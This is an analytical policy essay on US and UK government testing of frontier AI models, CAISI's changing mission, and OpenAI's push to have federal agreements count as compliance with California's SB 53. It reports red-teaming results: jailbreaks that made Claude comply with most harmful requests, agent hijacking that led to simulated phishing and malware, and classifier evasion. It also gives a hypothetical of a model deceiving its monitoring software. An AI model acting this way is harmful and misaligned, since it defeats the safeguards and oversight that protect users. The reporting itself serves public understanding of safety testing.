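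For o1, the US institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Most scores fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice scores had overstated the models' ability.

The US institute's biology questions covered ordinary research and did not measure what the models knew about biological weapons. Its staff wrote that they remained uncertain how o1's biology abilities would translate into real-world risk. UK AISI also assessed biology but did not publish its findings, so the public record is weakest in one of the areas where government testers can contribute the most.

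The o1 test gives some support to OpenAI's argument that the federal government has the expertise on such dangers. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

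### The weakness in Claude's safeguards

The most worrying result of the Claude test concerned safeguards. The testers sent the model harmful requests together with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The US institute found that variants of publicly known jailbreaks got the model to answer most of the harmful requests.

UK AISI tested the new version of the model with an attack it had prepared for the previous version. The unmodified attack got the new version to comply with 78 percent of one set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 98 percent within five attempts. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined person.

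*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the results in both biology and safeguards "significant shortcomings". That description is fair for the safeguards, but it goes further than the published evidence on biological capabilities, where the model mostly trailed the experts on questions about ordinary research.

The institutes were more restrained in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They noted that other AI systems had the same weakness and that developers may have further defences against misuse. They did not report what Anthropic changed, if anything, after receiving their initial findings.

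The o1 test did not cover safeguards. Testing them would have had limited value because the version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

The Claude report also shows that by the autumn of 2024 Anthropic was giving the testers a version of the model that the public could not use, which NIST had left unclear when it withheld the memoranda. The US institute used this helpful-only version to score the model's answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary version might have refused to read them.

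### What the companies reported in September 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives more specific numbers and dates than Anthropic's account. It covers one project with each institute.

The US institute, by then renamed CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product released in July 2025 that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system worked, and after its release they attacked it and found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

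The testers first thought nobody could exploit these flaws, but after further work they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI's project began in May 2025 and tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement, and its classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful material. OpenAI did not say how many reports led to a fix or how long the fixes took.

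OpenAI said UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. An attack that worked across many harmful requests now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned them.

OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the step-by-step reasoning of the AI models that monitored conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and it stopped its system from banning their accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations of its systems in response to what the testers found.

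Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic released those models, and found further weaknesses afterwards.

Anthropic listed five kinds of finding but did not give a total or any repair times. Most were ways of disguising a harmful request so that the classifiers failed to recognise it. In one case Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because patching the single attack would have left related weaknesses open. The most recent attack came from an automated system that the testers built. Anthropic wrote that it was using this attack to improve its safeguards, so the repair was apparently still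 under way.

Anthropic gave testers as much access as OpenAI did. It supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, details of how the safeguards worked, and a record of known weaknesses. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had helped. The teams were in touch every day at critical times.

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given the institute's testers in-depth access, including to unpublished tools and details of safeguards. It referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presented the work as part of a task President Trump had given CAISI, to help protect the private sector from AI security risks.

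### Access, discovery and effect on release

Saying that voluntary testing worked could mean that developers gave access, that testers found something the developer had missed, or that a finding changed a release. The evidence is much better for the first two than for the third.

Developers gave the testers access, as both sides confirm. That access seems to have deepened between 2024 and 2025, as weeks of testing turned into months of joint work on safeguards. But the evidence comes from only two companies, both of which had volunteered. It doesn't show that the testers had enough time before each release, and the two joint reports cover only a small part of the US institute's evaluations.

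The 2024 reports are only modest evidence that the testing discovered anything new. In the capability tests, the new models mostly performed similarly to existing ones, and the jailbreaks drew heavily on known techniques. Anthropic may already have known that its model was vulnerable to them.

The 2025 accounts are much stronger evidence, although they come from the developers. OpenAI called the two vulnerabilities CAISI found "novel", and Anthropic is unlikely to have redesigned its safeguards over a problem it had already dealt with. Companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, so these admissions are credible. But they have a reason to publicise flaws they fixed quickly, so the repair within one business day may not be typical.

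Customers very likely received better-protected products because of the testing, though whether the findings changed a release depends on what counts as a change. OpenAI revised its safeguards repeatedly from May through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic also used the institutes' findings, some of which came before release, to strengthen its classifiers.

Neither company described postponing, restricting or cancelling a release because of what a government tester found. The testing may still have worked, because a company that fixes a flaw in time has no need to delay. OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI found the two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent by attacking the released product. If so, they could not have delayed its release.

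### Whether a legal duty would have brought the same access

A defender of voluntary agreements can argue that the testers got more through trust than they would have under a law. Legislators writing a testing bill in 2024 would probably not have thought to require live classifier scores or the reasoning of a monitoring model. Even a well-drafted list of requirements would not have made OpenAI's engineers build special configurations for the testers or meet them every week. Anthropic might also have withheld its record of known weaknesses for fear of liability.

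OpenAI added that continuing work can go deeper than a single pre-release test. Its experience with ChatGPT Agent supports this, because a duty to test that ended on release day would not have covered CAISI's later attacks.

This is a good argument about the depth of access, and a legislature that ignored it could end up with testers who receive only what the statute lists. But a law could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more, and it could penalize them for refusing access without penalizing them for the flaws testers find. The record doesn't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have been less open under such a law, because neither the joint reports nor the companies' posts describe testing under a legal duty. It also doesn't help predict how a reluctant company would respond to a voluntary request.

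Opponents of relying on the agreements can reply that the published cases were easy ones, in which the testers reported a flaw, the company agreed that it was a flaw, and its engineers began fixing it. It would be harder if the testers thought a model too dangerous to release and the company disagreed, perhaps with a launch date already set and a competitor close behind. The two joint reports and the posts from OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe any such dispute.

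That is a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't prove that no tester objected. An objection could have stayed private, as the terms of the memoranda did. The institutes had also declined to judge whether either model was fit for release, so their joint reports were unlikely to include one.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the closest example of what happens after an unwelcome finding. The institutes shared their initial results with Anthropic before it released the model. Four weeks after the release, the public learned that the model's safeguards would not reliably stop someone determined to misuse it. Anthropic may well have been right to go ahead, since other public models had similar weaknesses and the new one was not much more capable. The institutes did not write that they had wanted a delay, and they had no announced power to impose one.

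## 2025: the US institute becomes CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly left the US institute in early February 2025, about seven weeks after it published the o1 report. President Trump had already revoked the executive order behind much of its early work, and his plans for the institute were unclear, as Dastin reported for Reuters. Over the next eight months his administration kept the institute open, renamed it and gave it new duties.

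### Departures and cuts

The institute stayed open after the order was revoked. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had also left at the start of the year. By late February, neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, who are usually in their first year at an agency, expected to lose their jobs within days. The report described the institute as "gutted". Meyer put the expected cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Most of the institute's staff were new enough to be on probation, so they had reason to fear for their jobs.

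The actual cuts were much smaller. Axios (2025) confirmed in early March that NIST had fired 73 probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies, and none were technical staff. The figure does not include resignations, and people who can test AI models can easily find work in the private sector.

In March, before its name changed, the institute issued a new agreement for the outside scientists who work with it. According to B&T, citing a report in Wired, the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills the institute expected of these scientists, and it added the aim of reducing "ideological biases".

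That month the White House was collecting comments for a national AI plan. Several companies and policy groups wanted the institute to survive, according to Just Security's summary of the comments. Anthropic and others asked the administration to keep it intact and give it statutory powers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted to "preserve but refocus" it, and OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing and said he favoured a light-touch approach based on standards.

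### The old mission and the new one

Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said censorship and regulations had for too long been "used under the guise of national security", and innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". If he meant the institute's own work, the complaint was misplaced, because the institute had no power to limit anyone. Biden's reporting requirement did bind companies, but Trump had already ended it.

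The change is clearer from the duties listed in the same statement than from Lutnick's remarks. The closest equivalent for the old institute is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024.

| Subject | The institute in May 2024 | CAISI in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices and support coordination around it | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI |
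| Testing | Test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks" | Lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Developers | Work closely with industry | Establish voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Guidance | Guidelines on testing and on reducing risks | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
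| Foreign models | No mention | Assess rivals' AI systems, their spread, and any hidden malicious behaviour or foreign influence |
| Foreign governments | Build a global scientific network of safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad |

CAISI kept the functions that matter most for the memoranda. It would still sign voluntary agreements and test for hacking and biological risks, the two areas where other federal agencies had helped with o1. Under the statement, it would also work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, so the federal expertise that OpenAI had praised in its letter to Wiener remained available.

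The goal of advancing a science of AI safety disappeared, as did the civil society groups that the 2024 announcement had listed among the institute's partners. The move from "emerging" to "demonstrable" risks may matter more in practice. In 2024 the institute had tested how well Claude and o1 could improve other AI models. This ability had caused no known harm, and the institute measured it to notice early if it became dangerous. Because the new list of risks begins with "such as", CAISI can continue these tests, but a director with a small budget could reasonably read the list as a reason to drop them.

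CAISI's duty to argue abroad against regulating American AI companies can conflict with its job of finding faults in their models. If CAISI finds a serious weakness in an American model, a foreign government could cite it to justify a rule that CAISI is supposed to oppose. The old institute also wanted American companies to succeed, but its announced mission did not include opposing other countries' rules.

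Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said more cautiously that the federal focus appeared to be shifting from safety to security. Carvao is right about the priorities, but he overstates the old institute's public accountability, since NIST had kept the memoranda secret under Biden.

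### What the AI Action Plan assigned to CAISI

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier AI systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies with expertise in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, an unofficial copy). The plan's reasoning was that American models were the most advanced, so dangers found in them would probably appear in foreign models soon afterwards.

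This is a good argument for testing American models early, but it would support a legal duty as well as it supports a partnership. The plan did not propose such a duty, and it praised Trump for rescinding Biden's order, which it said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Under the plan, CAISI was also to check foreign rivals' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone can trigger later) and foreign influence, and to measure how widely people used them. It was to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate.

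CAISI's smaller tasks included writing guidance for federal agencies that wanted to run their own evaluations, holding meetings on testing methods at least twice a year, and helping developers protect their technology from spies and insiders. It was also to work with the Pentagon's research agency on understanding and controlling AI systems, and with other departments on security standards for data centres and on responding to AI incidents.

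This is a lot of work for an office as small as CAISI. The institute's budget was $10 million in the 2024 financial year. For 2026 it was about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and a third of that was a loan from a federal technology fund. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Unless the work overlaps, time its staff spend on Chinese models leaves them less time for unreleased American ones.

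### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's first big publication under the plan, released on 30 September 2025, was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company publishes its models' weights.

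The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. The security results were worse for DeepSeek:

- CAISI tried to hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions that would pull them away from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models did. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
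- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The security tests gave useful information to any business thinking of building on DeepSeek, and because the weights are public, other researchers can check the results. The 94 percent should be read alongside a test from less than a year earlier, when the institute's jailbreaks mostly worked on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that American developers had only recently got ahead on this problem. If CAISI reached the closed American models through their developers' services, the 8 percent may partly reflect filters around those models.

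The claim about cost has weaker support. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but it based this on a single American model, which cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. That shows a buyer could do better than DeepSeek, but not that American models are generally cheaper.

The presentation of the report is also open to criticism. Lutnick said the report showed clearly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". The joint reports of 2024 were far more cautious. When a minister uses test results to advertise his country's products, it becomes harder for foreigners to trust the testers, even if the testing was sound.

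CAISI's later work suggests that its staff did not simply produce the results Lutnick would have liked. In a 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, CAISI reported that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded, and judged the model probably more robust against such attacks than other models with public weights. CAISI was also more precise about censorship when it evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, which matters to English-speaking customers.

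CAISI also published its DeepSeek results itself, whereas OpenAI disclosed the details of the flaws CAISI found that summer in an American product, ChatGPT Agent. One likely reason is that CAISI needs American companies to keep volunteering their unreleased models and has little to lose by embarrassing DeepSeek.

### An institute without a statute

Lutnick could change the institute's mission by announcement because Congress had never set one. FedScoop noted in 2026 that the institute still lacked formal authorisation from Congress. It works as part of NIST, which Congress did create, so the lack of its own statute does not invalidate its agreements. But its purpose depends on the administration in office. Before the renaming, the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that without legislation the institute's scope could shift or the department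 could eliminate it.

The change did little harm to developers with a memorandum, but it could have done more to a legislator who had relied on one. Suppose a senator had decided in 2024 that a testing law was unnecessary because the institute was already looking for emerging risks in new models. By June 2025, the Commerce Department had told the institute to focus on demonstrable risks. The senator would have had no vote on this and could not have checked whether the memoranda allowed it, because they were unpublished.

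Defenders of the agreements can reasonably answer that the testing continued anyway. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson was willing to criticize the administration, and in February had called the expected cuts a gift to China. The work on ChatGPT Agent and on Anthropic's classifiers supports his view, since CAISI did much of it after the renaming.

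The memoranda also outlasted Biden's compulsory reporting duty, which rested on an executive order rather than a statute. The testing survived because the new administration wanted it to. One change of president is weak evidence that it would survive another. Carson himself said lawmakers now had to ensure that CAISI had "sufficient resources and authority", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

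A statute would help less than its supporters sometimes suggest. NIST has one, and the administration still fired 73 of its employees. A president can also leave a director's post empty or ask for a smaller budget. A statute can, however, list the tests the institute must run, so a secretary who wanted to drop one would have to persuade Congress.

Members of Congress have tried to establish the institute in law since 2024, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and others sought to do so through a spending bill, according to Brookings. His later draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It also contained a clause overriding state AI laws, which Transformer reported had left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

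Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, though Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew how much money it needed (Roll Call, 2026). The Great American AI Act describes a centre that develops voluntary standards, as does the Senate bill that OpenAI supported in 2024 and senators reintroduced in February. Either bill would have made it harder for a future secretary to abolish CAISI, but developers could still have refused to let it test their models.

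## March to September 2025: OpenAI asks that an agreement count as compliance with state law

In March 2025, while the institute's future was still uncertain, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws on frontier models if they let the government test their models. In August it asked California to treat an agreement with a federal agency as compliance with the state's rules. In September California enacted a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), without granting the request.

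### The exchange OpenAI offered in March

The White House received more than 8,000 comments on its planned AI Action Plan, according to *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025). OpenAI sent its comments on 13 March. In them, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, headed his first proposal "Preemption", the legal term for federal law overriding state law.

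Lehane proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. The framework would give companies a single point of contact with the government's security and economic agencies.

The government would learn about the risks and abilities of new models, partly through test facilities on federal agencies' secure premises. It would also compare American models with foreign ones, check foreign models for backdoors and coordinate technical standards.

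Participating companies would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and strong protection for any information they shared. They would also get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) described the offer as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models.

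In June, the Commerce Department gave CAISI much of the government's share of this work, but the department could not give companies relief from state law. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". In December 2025, President Trump said he would sign an executive order to override state AI laws, and the National Law Review suggested that OpenAI's footnote might already have undermined the order's legal basis. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the White House was still urging Congress to preempt state laws.

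OpenAI's plan would have required Congress to pass a law that kept testing voluntary but exempted participating companies from some state rules. The exemption could be a strong incentive for a company facing lawsuits under a state law. But Lehane did not say how much a company had to do to qualify, so one that attended a few briefings might qualify as well as one that gave testers a helpful-only model for two months.

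Lehane also did not make the protection from state liability depend on what the testers found. Under the plan as he described it, a company could learn of a serious flaw from federal testers, release the model without fixing the flaw, and keep its protection. Elsewhere in the same document, he wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't, but the preemption proposal includes no way to do this.

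### The missing national rules

In *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, an article for The Verge, Nguyen (2025) quoted Dean Ball of the libertarian Mercatus Center, who said that OpenAI's preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen wrote that federal law overrides state law in several fields, but that OpenAI had not proposed a national framework to replace the laws the states were working on. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

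OpenAI complained about a patchwork of state laws, which a single national law would have fixed. But under its plan, a participating company would have faced no binding rules on frontier model security unless Congress passed some separately.

The worry about a patchwork had some basis. Nguyen reported that legislators in 48 states were considering 893 AI bills by mid-March, compared with 734 in all of 2024. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told her he had never heard of another subject that attracted 800 bills in the first 70 days of a year.

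Lehane used a similar figure, 781 bills, to show how much relief companies needed. But these bills dealt with many subjects, including political deception, fake intimate images and the running of utilities during natural disasters, while his request for preemption covered only rules on frontier model security. A request this narrow is easier to defend, but a count that includes bills about deepfakes is poor evidence for it. In March 2025 no state had a law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and SB 53 was the first, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

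OpenAI was not alone in wanting the federal government to override state laws. Just Security compared submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable (an association of chief executives) and others, and named preemption as one of the themes on which they converged. The Hill reported that several companies and groups wanted a clearer federal framework but strongly opposed rules that they thought would hamper innovation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), a commentary sympathetic to the request, presented speed as the advantage of preemption, which could eliminate hundreds of pending bills instantly.

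The American Bankers Association took a different view of regulation. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* quotes its senior counsel, Ryan Miller, who wrote that compliance requirements and specialised regulators had given banking "an environment of trust and responsible innovation". Banks already pay for supervision, so they lose little by recommending it to other industries. Still, his comment is a useful reply to the assumption that a regulated industry must fall behind.

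### The letter to Newsom

On 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) made a new request, this time to Governor Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047. Lehane did not name the bill but mentioned requirements "being contemplated in California" for frontier models.

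He asked the state to consider frontier developers compliant with its requirements if they sign a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. Signing the EU code is voluntary and helps developers show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, but no federal testing law underlies an agreement with CAISI.

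A rule of this kind is a compliance pathway, under which a company that meets the terms of one regime is treated as obeying another. It would have given OpenAI much of what it had wanted from preemption without an act of Congress, because California can decide what counts as obeying its own law. OpenAI would also have qualified immediately, because it already had an agreement with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code.

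Lehane's first reason was that the EU code already created requirements similar to many of those under discussion in California. He did not make the same claim about the agreement with CAISI, which he described as a commitment to evaluations of "national security-related capabilities". A developer would have needed only one of the two, so it could have qualified through the CAISI agreement alone.

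His second reason was that federal and international bodies had the expertise to carry out tests "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that required sensitive information and knowledge of national security. He argued that states serious about safety should encourage developers to work with those bodies. OpenAI had used a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024.

The third reason was competition with China. Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their US rivals with inconsistent standards. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had hampered California's aerospace industry. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, and asked the state to spare smaller developers from requirements that larger ones could meet more easily.

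### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. It imposes its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

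A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

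All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If employees who work on these risks warn the Attorney General or a federal authority about a serious danger to the public, developers may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

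The Attorney General can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

An agreement with CAISI would provide little of this. NIST kept the 2024 memoranda secret, so the comparison below relies on what the government and the companies have announced.

| Measure | SB 53 as enacted | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | No announced duty |
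| Public report on each new model | Required | Tests can supply findings, but the developer decides what to publish |
| Oversight of internal use | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments | Only if the developer gives access at that stage |
| Incident reports | Required within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No announced duty |
| Whistleblower protection | Required | None announced |
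| Government testing before release | Not required | Yes, when the developer gives access |

The duplication Lehane complained of is therefore hard to find between SB 53 and the federal agreement. They overlap mainly where a company can use CAISI's findings in its own risk assessment, and there the agreement makes it easier to comply with the state law.

His argument from expertise doesn't apply to SB 53 or SB 1047, because neither bill asked state officials to test models. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, and its report on a new model must explain how far they were involved. A company that involved none could say so and still comply with the reporting duty, unless its framework had promised otherwise.

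An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by making developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. According to an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The earlier version of the bill didn't require outside testing of models either, and CAISI, which tested models and safeguards, didn't do audits of this kind.

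*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September, lists several changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made the summaries about internal use confidential. The analysis does not connect any of these changes with OpenAI, which had sent its letter to the governor a month earlier.

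Lehane's point about China does not depend on overlap, and it is partly right, because California could collect a fine much more easily from a company in San Francisco than from one in Hangzhou. But the same is true of every American law that restricts AI companies, including a federal one. How much this matters depends on how much the law burdens companies, and SB 53 mostly requires them to produce documents. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to lose its lead over Chinese rivals because it has to publish a safety framework once a year.

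### Larkfield takes the compliance pathway

Suppose California had added OpenAI's rule to SB 53. Larkfield, the invented developer, has revenue above $500 million, and its model Tern is above the computing threshold. Larkfield signs a memorandum with CAISI in January and counts as compliant with the state's requirements from that day.

In February CAISI tests Tern for biological and hacking risks and finds a weakness in a filter, which Larkfield repairs. So far the arrangement has done more for public safety than SB 53 alone would have, because under the state law nobody would have been sent to look for the weakness.

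In April, Larkfield's staff discover that a copy of Tern, which writes code inside the company, has been deceiving the software that monitors it. No test was designed to provoke this, and the engineers conclude that the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under SB 53 as enacted, this is a critical safety incident, and Larkfield has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Under OpenAI's rule, Larkfield does not have to tell California. It could tell CAISI, but no announced term of the agreements requires it to.

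If an engineer who works on these risks thought her managers were hiding a problem, SB 53 would let her go to the Attorney General without losing her job. Lehane asked that developers count as compliant with the state's "requirements" but did not say whether these included the protection of employees, so she would need a lawyer to tell her whether she was still protected.

In June, Larkfield releases Tern without publishing a summary of its risk assessments. In July, it ends the memorandum by letter. Lehane's condition was that a developer "enter into" an agreement. He did not say what should happen if the developer later left the agreement, or stayed in it but stopped submitting models.

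Lehane's three-page letter was a proposal that he offered to discuss with Newsom's staff, so a defender of OpenAI could fairly object to reading it as if it were a statute. Legislators could easily have written that the exemption ends when the agreement does and never affects employees' rights. But careful drafting would not solve the problem that arose in April. CAISI's agreements provide for testing, which is a separate protection from the duty to report incidents, so a company could fully honour its agreement and still not tell the state about an incident.

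### The narrower pathway in SB 53

California accepted a version of Lehane's argument about duplication, but only for incident reports. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

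A developer that wants to use the alternative must tell the office. It then counts as complying with the state's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, even if that standard does not require any report to California. If it falls short of the federal standard, it also breaks the state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

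This is a much better design than the one in OpenAI's letter, because a company has to meet an equivalent standard rather than merely sign up to one. It also shows that legislators can avoid duplication without exempting a company from duties that no other regime covers. An agreement with CAISI would not qualify for this pathway, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document, and NIST has announced no standard for reporting incidents under it.

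SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract with CAISI prohibited Larkfield from disclosing a classified finding, California could not fine the company for leaving it out of a report, but Larkfield would still have to file the rest of the report. The company might also have trouble relying on this clause, since a memorandum that neither side can enforce may not be a contract.

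SB 53 could also help enforce a voluntary agreement. Larkfield could promise in its published framework to give CAISI access to every new model. The law would then require it to keep that promise, and the Attorney General could seek a fine if it released a model without the tests. Larkfield could withdraw the promise by changing the framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change. OpenAI had instead asked California to count the federal agreement as compliance with state law.

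### How other companies and trade groups responded

Anthropic, which had the same kind of agreement with the federal institute as OpenAI, supported SB 53. In its letter, which the Assembly committee printed, it wrote that frontier AI safety was ideally a federal matter, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. It feared that without the bill, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete.

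That fear explains why a company might want a law requiring what it already does. A voluntary practice costs money that a less careful competitor can save, so requiring it of every large developer protects the careful ones. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to say this, since it had built much of its reputation on safety. But its support makes it hard to argue that SB 53 was too burdensome for a frontier developer with a CAISI agreement.

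The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list OpenAI, Google or Microsoft as supporting or opposing the bill. It warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

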